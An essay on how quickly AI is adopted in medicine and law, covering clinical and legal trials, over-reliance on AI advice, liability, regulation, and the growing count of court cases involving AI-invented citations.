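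Two later trials, also with GPT-4, had more favourable results for doctors using the model. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* gave 92 doctors five cases about what to do next for a patient. Doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, according to *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on second opinions from AI. *From Tool to Teammate* tested a customised GPT-4 with instructions to collaborate with the doctor. *AI Consilium* reports that doctors using it did better than those with ordinary references, whether they consulted it before or after forming an opinion. Doctors with the model did not clearly beat the model alone in either trial.

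Newer systems have widened the gap. PSM's *ШІ Microsoft перевершив лікарів у тестах на діагностику*, a Ukrainian news report, describes results that *Science* published in October 2026 for MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system in which several AI agents propose diagnoses, debate them and choose tests. On 304 hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for general practitioners who could use reference works and the internet. On 325 emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. The comparison favors the AI because the doctors worked alone from text, without the specialists they would normally ask.

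Results like these create pressure to drop the human check. Suppose a model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and a doctor reviews every answer. She rejects half of its 100 errors and gets three-quarters of those cases right herself, which helps about 38 patients. She also rejects a fifth of its 900 correct answers, and in a quarter of those cases her own answer is wrong, which harms 45. If a better model is right in 990 cases and she reviews it in the same way, she helps about four patients and harms about 50.

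These numbers are invented, but they show that a doctor's check is worth having only if the doctor rejects wrong answers much more often than right ones, which gets harder as models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor expect human oversight to limit how fast AI takes over risky work. If the model alone keeps outperforming the doctor and model together, the safety argument for oversight weakens, and oversight will have to depend more on law and custom.

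TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* describes a study of 98 patients who talked to AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot, before seeing a doctor in Boston in 2025. Clinicians monitored the conversations and never had to stop one for safety, though they flagged one invented statement and added clarifications in five cases. According to Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google's special chatbot shows a strong future*, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual one in 90% of cases. But the study had no comparison group, and with only 98 conversations, the true rate of safety stops could still be about one in 33.

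### Fewer readers for mammograms

In breast screening, a large trial has already justified reducing human checks. In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard or to AI-supported reading. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) reports that AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

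To check whether fewer human readings would mean more missed cancers, the researchers counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so the AI group did at least as well. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

A health service that wants to use AI in this way now has much less reason to wait. But the result applies to one system in one national programme, and it could not have come quickly, because interval cancers take time to appear.

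### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a chain of private clinics in Nairobi, has tested a general language model in ordinary care. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. The clinics' record software sends the notes from each visit to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the tool, AI Consult, shows a coloured signal. Green means no concern, yellow gives advice the clinician can ignore, and red gives a warning the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button for feedback and did so in only about 60% of visits, so Penda made the new version run automatically.

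*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without an AI tool that supports clinicians' decisions. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool. The study was not a randomised trial, and several of its authors worked for OpenAI.

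Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers, who treated 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, to work with or without AI. They counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms or a missed diagnosis. The rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured AI, but either difference could be due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

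As in the earlier study, expert reviewers were more likely to find the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI. A panel of family doctors reviewed 1,000 outputs that had triggered red warnings and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians nevertheless followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%. The panel thought 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. One reason clinicians did not follow advice, which Penda had noticed during development, was that they found it awkward to change a plan they had already explained to the patient.

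This trial makes it easier for a clinic to adopt such a tool, since the researchers found no sign that it caused harm and the model cost about four cents per patient. But it also gives the clinic less reason to adopt one, because patients didn't measurably recover better. The researchers estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. At this trial's pace, enrolling that many would take well over two years.

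Developers don't wait that long. By the time the results appeared in June 2026, even the free version of ChatGPT had switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 Instant. Anyone who insists on proof that the current model saves lives will probably only ever have evidence about an older one. Regulators and most cautious institutions will have to decide how far a good result for one model applies to its successor.

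### Law students

Randomised trials of legal work have mostly used students. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) had students complete realistic tasks with or without GPT-4. Sixty students did four tasks each, according to Legal Futures' *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds*. GPT-4 made them much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently.

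*AI-Powered Lawyering* repeated the exercise with two newer tools: o1-preview, an early "thinking" model from OpenAI, and Vincent AI, which bases its answers on a collection of legal sources. The 127 students each did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent (Michigan Law, 2025). The tasks included drafting a contract and writing to a client. Both tools improved quality in four of the six tasks and saved time in nearly all of them, according to LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025).

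This trial addresses the doubts of lawyers who avoid AI because they don't expect it to help. It does little to reassure firms that worry about confidentiality, because the students worked for invented clients and no confidential information was at risk. A trial like this also doesn't show what happens when a lawyer submits an invented citation to a judge. The trial used o1-preview, which is long obsolete, so gains with current models may be larger. But experienced lawyers may gain less than students, who have less expertise of their own.

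### When the advice is wrong

The human check protects patients only if doctors notice bad advice. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
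|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers got fewer than half right when the suggestion was wrong. These percentages would probably not carry over to a clinic, because real screening software is wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and nobody's health depended on the answers in the experiment.

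AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

Wrong advice from chatbots has a similar effect. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI received chatbot suggestions for six cases. The researchers planted serious errors in one group's suggestions for three of the cases, and that group reasoned less accurately. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether training helped, only that it wasn't enough to prevent this effect. Doctors also seem to follow bad human advice about as readily. When researchers attributed the same wrong advice to an AI system or to a human expert, accuracy fell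 by a similar amount.

A more recent experiment, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), had 46 doctors each answer 16 questions about skin conditions, then reconsider after seeing a model's answers and cited sources. The invitation did not mention that some answers and citations were wrong. As the title indicates, the doctors became more accurate overall but also relied on some of the wrong answers. If a model is right most of the time, doctors who rely on it will be more accurate on average but still make some mistakes they would have avoided alone.

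Timing may explain why clinicians in Nairobi ignored so much good advice while the radiologists accepted so much bad advice. AI Consult commented on decisions the clinician had already recorded, while the radiologists saw the suggestion as they were making up their minds. If timing is the reason, a chatbot that checks a finished treatment plan is safer than one that supplies the plan, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But *From Tool to Teammate* found gains whether the AI's advice came before or after the clinician's own assessment, so this explanation remains uncertain.

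Over-reliance gives careful hospitals a reason to delay adopting AI if they had planned for their doctors to catch its errors. It doesn't slow individual doctors in the same way, because people who rely too much on a tool usually feel that it is working well.

### Skills after the AI is gone

Doctors who get used to AI may also do worse without it. Polish researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced polyp-detection software. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to Sánchez. A change in the mix of patients between the two periods could explain some of the fall.

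A Norwegian trial didn't find the same thing. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used detection software, and counted the procedures in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
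|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse once the software was gone than at the start. Experienced doctors' estimated odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower, with a plausible range from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish estimate, 31% lower, is outside that range, so a loss that large looks unlikely in Norway, but the studies counted different growths. The software also hadn't helped the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have come to depend on it.

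In law, there is some evidence of a lasting benefit. Midwest Frontier AI reports that four University of Minnesota professors ran a trial with about 100 second- and third-year students. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that students who used AI early in the work did better later, even after the researchers took it away. But the researchers also saw risks when students used AI to revise their analysis.

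If skill loss is real, it could slow adoption at first by giving medical schools and hospitals a good reason to hold back. Later it would make adoption hard to reverse. A hospital might keep a faulty tool running because its doctors had become less skilled than they were before the tool arrived.

### What colleagues think

Using AI may also hurt a doctor's reputation among colleagues. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, 276 clinicians each read one of three descriptions of a doctor and rated the doctor's clinical skill from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.93 for the doctor who didn't use AI, 4.99 for the one who used it to verify a decision and 3.79 for the one who relied on it as their main decision-making tool.

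Presenting the AI as a check removed slightly more than half the penalty. Alexander's doctor, who asks ChatGPT to look over a treatment plan, would therefore still lose some respect by admitting it. The raters were not hostile to AI, giving it a mildly favourable 4.30 for improving accuracy, and 4.96 for a version customised by the institution.

A doctor can avoid the penalty by not disclosing AI use, so stigma is a weak barrier to private use, but it may do more to slow diffusion. Colleagues can't copy AI use they don't see, which lowers q in the Bass model, and a hospital can't learn from errors that nobody connects to a chatbot. The higher rating for institutional tools suggests that official approval could lead some doctors to disclose their use, and reported use could then jump without much change in what doctors do. However, the experiment measured reactions to a written description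 of a stranger, and people may be more forgiving of a colleague whose work they know.

### What jurors think

Doctors told the American Medical Association that they wanted clear liability rules before trusting AI. Those rules are still unsettled, but several researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. In the first such study, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer showed 2,000 American adults a case in which AI recommended either standard or unusual treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed.

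Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) report in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that American experiments suggest jurors are harder on doctors who reject AI advice. The usual fear is the opposite, that doctors will be sued for following it. Their own trial extended the question to legal systems where court-appointed experts decide who is at fault.

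Radiologists can face legal trouble for overlooking what AI has found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a 2025 study in which more than 1,300 adults considered a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by a company that sells radiology AI software, gives the percentages who held the radiologist liable.

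| What the AI did | Liable for missed brain bleed | Liable for missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Caught it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

When jurors in the brain-bleed case learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share who blamed the radiologist dropped from 72.9% to 48.8%. The drop gives hospitals a reason to measure their tools' error rates, which takes time.

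A follow-up with 282 participants, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, varied whether the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, or twice, before and after seeing the AI's result. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that jurors sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice, and Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) puts the difference between the two workflows at almost 50%. The legally safer workflow therefore gives up some of the time that AI was supposed to save.

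These jurors read a short summary and heard no lawyers or expert witnesses, so the percentages are a poor forecast of real verdicts. But if their reactions are typical, liability discourages hospitals from installing tools that record every warning, and it pushes doctors who already have such tools to follow their advice even when it is wrong. Liability has less effect on a doctor who asks a chatbot the same question on her own phone, because the hospital's records would contain no warning for a jury to see.

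## Rules, liability and reported failures

A rule slows AI adoption only if it covers the tool, somebody enforces it, and people change their behavior in response. Narayanan and Kapoor expect rules to slow adoption in high-stakes domains. But lawmakers wrote most rules on medical and legal services for products and licensed professionals, and a general chatbot is neither.

### What counts as a medical device

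The FDA regulates software as a medical device when its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. How customers use it matters much less. OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant, so a doctor who asks it about a drug interaction isn't using a medical device, at least as the agency has applied the law so far. That reading gets harder to defend as OpenAI advertises ChatGPT's medical abilities.

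Congress has also exempted some software that is plainly medical. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software isn't a device if it meets four conditions: it doesn't analyse scans or signals from other devices, it works with medical information such as patient records or guidelines, it advises a health professional, and it lets her review the basis for its recommendations so that she doesn't rely primarily on them (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026).

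This last condition makes the human check part of the law. But the exemption covers only software for professionals. A company that builds a careful symptom checker for patients is probably making a device, while a company whose general-purpose chatbot answers the same question probably isn't, so the rule is hardest on companies that openly offer medical advice.

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software had to offer more than one recommendation to qualify for the exemption, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). A program that proposed a single antibiotic was therefore a device, even if no other antibiotic would have worked. On 6 January 2026 the agency announced that it would not enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation where only one is "clinically appropriate". Arnold & Porter points out that the agency doesn't define that term.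 The agency also dropped a passage that classified software for time-critical decisions as a device.

The changes are modest, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA kept its overall approach. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* gives an example of how the agency now distinguishes exempt software from devices. Software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from her weight, smoking history, blood pressure and lab results can be exempt, but it becomes a device if it predicts an imminent event. Sepsis alarms seem to make that kind of prediction, and hundreds of hospitals had installed one before the FDA set out its stricter reading in 2022.

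### Did regulators follow the boldest users?

In January 2025 the FDA rejected a petition against several of its old positions, according to an article in the National Law Review (2026), but it gave way a year later. If it had learned in the meantime that doctors were using chatbots safely, Alexander's side could claim that the boldest users had influenced the regulator.

The public record points to politics instead. Another National Law Review (2026) article links the change to the Trump administration's promise to deregulate AI. The FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, although Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the guidance doesn't mention AI. They also find it unusual that the agency made such changes without asking for public comment. Makary wants to scrap at least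 half of the FDA's guidance documents on digital health, according to the newsletter The Compliance Signal.

Doctors who consult ChatGPT had little reason to lobby for the new guidance, because the old guidance never stopped them. The change mostly helps companies that sell dedicated tools to hospitals, so it may speed up institutional deployment, the slower route, though perhaps not by much. The FDA's guidance isn't legally binding, as Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* notes, and a later commissioner could reverse it. It also offers hospitals no protection if a patient sues.

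American states have moved in both directions. In 2025 Illinois barred companies from offering therapy by AI and therapists from letting AI make treatment decisions, though therapists may still use it for paperwork. A state can enforce this against a clinic or an app that advertises AI therapy, but it can do very little when someone talks to ChatGPT about their divorce.

Utah, by contrast, approved a pilot in which software can renew some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. This is delegation, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to come late in medicine. But the pilot resembles the process they describe, since the state chose a limited-risk decision and is watching the results. A doctor has already picked the drug and the patient has taken it, so the main danger is that the patient's health has changed since.

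The European Union's law is much stricter, but its main duties have not yet taken effect. The AI Act classifies much of the AI in medical devices as high-risk, along with systems for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and assisting judges. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks throughout a system's life, control the quality of its training data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and show that the system is accurate enough for its purpose. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, largely because the technical standards that companies need weren't ready.

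These duties can't be the direct cause of any caution among European hospitals today, though some may be holding back in anticipation. The delay also shows how a technology can spread faster than regulators act without anyone breaking a rule. Companies get another 16 months to put hiring and credit systems into service, and by then it will be more awkward for regulators to order their removal.

Regulators also tighten rules, as California's freeway ban on Waymo shows. But makers of medical software face less public pressure than robotaxi companies, and so far politics in Washington and Brussels has favoured looser rules for them.

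### Malpractice

Malpractice law does cover doctors' informal use of AI. An American patient who sues usually has to show that her doctor's care fell below the standard of a competent colleague and that this caused the harm. The doctor is responsible for the decision, whether the advice came from an approved tool, a chatbot or a textbook. But a patient who doesn't know that her doctor asked ChatGPT is unlikely to raise it.

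The legal standard of care can also change. In 1932 an American appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to pick up the weather forecast, although few tugboat companies supplied them at the time. Courts usually defer more to the customs of doctors than to those of tugboat owners. Still, if most doctors start checking prescriptions with AI, a doctor who doesn't may have to explain why. Mock jurors already seem harder on doctors who reject AI advice. Liability could therefore keep q, the Bass model's measure of imitation, low while AI use is rare and raise it once use is common.

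### Bans on practising law without a licence

Law has fewer product regulators than medicine but stronger protection for its professionals. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that, by default, three bottlenecks will keep AI from making legal outcomes cheaper: rules on who may provide legal services, opposing sides cancelling out each other's gains, and the need for people to read and decide.

In the United States it is illegal, and in some states a felony, to apply legal knowledge to another person's circumstances without a licence. This has been costly for LegalZoom, which automates routine legal documents. After customers sued it in Missouri in 2011, it paid compensation and changed its business. North Carolina's state bar won conditions on LegalZoom's work in 2015, and further lawsuits followed in California and New Jersey.

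New York's rules are harder to defend as consumer protection when applied to Upsolve, a nonprofit. More than 70% of Americans sued by debt collectors lose because they never respond. New York has a form that lets them respond by ticking boxes, but one box is for "laches", a defence based on the other side's unreasonable delay. Upsolve trained volunteers to explain such terms. A federal judge protected the scheme, but an appeals court overturned his order, leaving Upsolve exposed to the state's rules.

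The best objection to the importance of this bottleneck is that people have gone around it. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million American federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. People represented themselves in about 11% of cases for two decades, including during the Great Recession, and in 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a separate study of about 2.8 million filings, finds almost the same rise, from 11.33% before generative AI to 16.94% afterward.

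The increase came in types of case that mainly require telling a clear story, such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure. There was essentially none in patent or securities cases, which need sustained expertise. You would expect this pattern if chatbots were helping, but Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved it, because everyone got access to ChatGPT at once, which left no comparison group.

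They also ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged one of the 800 filed before ChatGPT, 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that such detectors often flag writing by people who aren't native English speakers and that light paraphrasing can defeat them. The single false alarm in 800 partly answers the first objection, and the second implies that the true share of AI-written complaints is higher than the detector found.

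Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* gives a better reason for caution. Depending on its settings, one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints filed in Santa Clara County, California, in 2026. After the Stanford researchers calibrated their method on filings that judges had found to contain invented material, they still saw signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints.

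The ban on unlicensed practice of law restrained a nonprofit with trained volunteers but did little to stop people from asking a chatbot. In the comments on the essay in AI as Normal Technology, a co-author replied that bar associations or individuals could still sue OpenAI or Anthropic and might win, as they did against LegalZoom. That is possible, but chatbots could prove as hard to ban as Uber was.

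Two states have relaxed the rules for providers. Arizona removed its limits on who may own a law firm, and the number of businesses it authorised rose from 19 in 2022 to 136 in 2025. Utah let companies apply for exemptions and received only 20 complaints. Lawyers and business groups nevertheless asked both states' supreme courts to restrict the experiments. Utah's court raised its requirements, and the number of authorised businesses there fell from 39 to 11. Lobbying by insiders slowed Utah's experiment despite scant evidence of harm to consumers, so legal caution of this kind isn't always about safety.

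### When both sides have AI

Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan cite discovery, the stage at which American litigants demand documents from each other, as a precedent for rivals cancelling out each other's gains. Searchable files could have made discovery cheap, but lawyers requested and handed over more documents, partly to wear each other down. A trade association of defence lawyers estimated that the parties hand over more than 1,000 pages for every page that reaches a trial.

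Big companies reported that their average spending on larger lawsuits rose from $66 million in 2000 (about $82 million in 2008 dollars) to $115 million in 2008, a real increase of about 40%. These figures come from companies that would like to see discovery restricted, and Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the evidence here is thin.

The strongest objection, from a reader of their essay, is that an arms race needs lawyers on both sides, and most people of modest means have none. A debt collector that already files lawsuits in bulk gains little from better drafting, but a defendant who would otherwise not have replied gains a lot from a competent reply. Abramowicz makes a more general version of this argument in *Law's Cost Disease*. If AI raises lawyers' productivity faster than productivity in other industries, more people will be able to enforce their rights, and defendants with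 strong cases will be less inclined to settle weak claims to avoid legal costs. He leaves open whether AI will be good enough for this.

The objection seems right about debt cases, where often the only thing missing is a reply. It is weaker for people who start lawsuits. Shah and Levy found little change in how self-represented plaintiffs' cases end, which suggests that chatbots have so far led more people to sue without making them more likely to win.

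### The time it takes to judge

Courts also have to read the filings. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan cite an estimate that litigation is likely to grow two- to fivefold, and only Congress can create more federal judgeships. Shah and Levy studied the first 180 days of self-represented cases. By mid-2025, the number of docket entries per court, such as motions, responses and orders, was 158% higher than before modern chatbots, and the cases were not ending any sooner.

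More than 60% of American federal judges have used AI at least once, according to *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026). Like the figure for doctors, this includes people who may have tried it only once. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their insistence on human involvement is a value and not an empirical finding. If judges let software do the reading without saying so, this bottleneck disappears.

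Some judges have issued orders containing errors after they or their staff used AI, and higher courts have reacted sharply. A federal judge in Mississippi blocked a state law on teaching about diversity in an order that cited a nonexistent decision, invented passages of the law and included statements from fictitious people. The court admitted that a law clerk had used AI and called the errors clerical. On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court above it, threw out the injunction and reassigned the case to another judge, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). An Oklahoma state judge told an investigator that he used ChatGPT for research and that one of his orders cited two nonexistent cases.

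These judges' offices didn't wait for an approved system, which supports Alexander's view. The Fifth Circuit's response supports Narayanan and Kapoor's, because it shows that an institution can still punish people for skipping a human check. But the court found the problem only because the order was full of obvious mistakes.

### Counting invented citations

The best-documented AI failures in any profession are legal citations to cases that don't exist. The first famous example came in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York personal injury suit against an airline. In 2023 the passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court asked for copies, they submitted text that ChatGPT had also written. Judge Kevin Castel fined them and their firm $5,000.

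*AI Hallucination Cases*, by Charlotin, is a public database of such decisions from around the world. It includes cases where the court found or implied that someone relied on material an AI had made up, plus a few where the court didn't confirm it. It leaves out fake citations that no court discussed. Sources that have reported its total at different times include Willison (2025), Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) and Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

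| Date | Decisions listed | Added per day since the previous date | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | – | Willison |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.7 | Bloomberg Government |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 | Charlotin |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 | Vaquill |

The total is still rising steeply, but it hasn't accelerated since the start of 2026. Decisions are dated by when Charlotin added them, not when courts made them, so the pattern may partly reflect how quickly one person can find them.

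Of the 2,184 cases, 1,492 are American. People representing themselves account for 885 of those and lawyers for 587. Vaquill counts 4 American cases involving lawyers from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to October. The United States has roughly 1.3 million lawyers, so even the 2026 figure is about one case for every 3,600 lawyers.

Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,609 errors in American filings, of which 53% were nonexistent cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that journalists found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or similar problems. In one, a police officer had told Microsoft's Copilot to turn interviews with a victim's mother into a "tear-jerking" statement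 that would win the highest sentence. The force took the officer off frontline duty.

Approved software doesn't remove the risk. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research in which legal tools that look up real sources still made things up 17% to 33% of the time. The database rarely shows which kind of tool was at fault, because only 117 of its 587 American entries for lawyers name one. About half of those mention ChatGPT, and 30 to 40 name a product made for lawyers.

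### What the penalties are like

Most penalties are light. Courts ordered payments in 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, and the median was $3,000, including both fines and awards of the other side's costs. In 116 entries the lawyer faced a professional sanction. One judge who found seven false or distorted quotations told the lawyer that ignorance of AI's risks "is no longer an excuse", fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

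A few courts have gone much further. In December 2025 and March 2026 a federal court in Oregon ordered penalties and costs of about $110,000, the largest American sum in the database involving a lawyer. A Colorado lawyer who blamed a legal intern for his fake citations was suspended for a year and a day, though he had to serve only 90 days. In *Flycatcher*, a New York trademark case, a lawyer kept citing nonexistent cases after the court had warned him, and the judge ended the case in favour of the other side, even though the lawyer's client probably knew nothing about the fake citations. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) adds that the lawyer later had to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

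Judges tend to be harsher when lawyers try to hide the mistake. The Fifth Circuit fined one lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. This approach is sensible, but it rewards lawyers more for being honest after they are caught than for checking their work beforehand.

### Whether penalties changed anything

Penalties haven't stopped lawyers from using AI. The share of legal professionals using general chatbots for work more than doubled in about a year, according to surveys, well after *Mata* had become a cautionary tale. In a survey of summer associates, the students law firms hire before they graduate, 96% used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

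The median penalty would cancel out less than five weeks of what a lawyer saves by using AI. Lawyers in 8am's survey saved about two and a half hours a week with AI, which is worth $650 at $260 an hour, an average rate that Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan quote for small firms. Most lawyers who use AI will never face a penalty. The comparison leaves out embarrassment and lost clients, which may well hurt more than the fine.

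Courts aren't trying to discourage AI use. The judge in *Flycatcher* wrote that she did not oppose using AI for legal research and writing, but she objected to the lawyer's refusal to check the results. The penalties therefore enforce roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, which is that a person stays responsible for the work. They don't slow AI's spread among lawyers.

They may have made lawyers more careful, but the database can't settle this. The number of decisions it records is roughly

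C = F × e × n × w

where F is the number of filings that people draft with AI, e is the share containing an invention that nobody removed, n is the share of those that an opponent or judge notices, and w is the share of noticed cases in which the judge writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision. If F, n and w each double, C rises eightfold with no change in carelessness.

Entries for American lawyers in Charlotin's database rose nearly fifteenfold, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025. The share of legal professionals using general chatbots rose at most two and a half times over roughly the same period, which leaves about a sixfold increase to explain. Part of that must come from heavier use by each lawyer, and part from better detection, since opponents had learned to look for fakes. Charlotin also started the database in April 2025, so he could follow that year's decisions as they appeared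 but had to search for older ones.

The number of recorded cases per day has stayed level since January 2026, which is more encouraging. If AI use in filings kept growing over that period, either the error rate fell or courts wrote about a smaller share of the errors. Penalties could have lowered the error rate, but newer models with web search probably invent fewer citations too.

Individual cases suggest that punishment works poorly on some people. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You’re Out* (2026) describes another New York case, *LiveVideo*, in which the court imposed a financial penalty, referred the plaintiff's lawyer for discipline and restricted further filings. More motions followed, nearly all with signs of AI fabrication. Policies don't guarantee care either. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn’t Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee of a firm that had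 trained more than 200 employees. When he learned that quotations in his brief were false, he removed the quotation marks but left the wrong account of the cases. The court fined him $2,500.

A falling count of fake cases might also hide other errors. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments or relied on decisions that other courts had set aside. Looking up the cited cases in a database doesn't reveal these errors, because the cases are real.

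### Harm from health advice

No database comparable to Charlotin's exists for chatbot health advice. The AI Incident Database is a public record of harm involving AI. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) reviews about 100 entries added to it between August and October 2025, including scams, deepfakes and cases of young people at risk from chatbots. This broad collection of reports can't be used to estimate how often medical advice goes wrong.

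Doctors publish reports of single cases, such as *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025). A 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride from his diet consulted ChatGPT and then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at a hospital paranoid and hallucinating and stayed for three weeks. His doctors never saw his conversation, so they couldn't be sure what ChatGPT had told him. When they asked it themselves what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide.

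The scarcity of such reports is poor evidence of safety. In court, opposing lawyers are paid to find fake citations and judges write up the result, but nobody has that job when a patient follows bad advice. Makers of medical devices must also report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, while makers of chatbots that aren't devices have no such duty. If ChatGPT's advice seriously harmed one in a million of the 40 million people who ask it about health each day, that would be about 40 people a day, and almost none would appear in any record.

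## AI companies, governments and armed forces as early adopters

In the AI Futures Project's forecast, the most important adopters are AI companies, the government (especially politicians and their staff) and the military, while doctors and lawyers play only a small part. If those three adopt AI quickly, the project expects large effects even if hospitals adopt it slowly. It was most confident that the companies would adopt quickly, since they face little regulation and are unusually good at using AI. In 2025 it saw no particular obstacle to their using each new model as soon as they had built it.

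This claim is harder to check than one about doctors because outsiders rarely get inside AI laboratories, armed forces keep secrets, and most of the published figures come from the adopters.

### AI companies as their own customers

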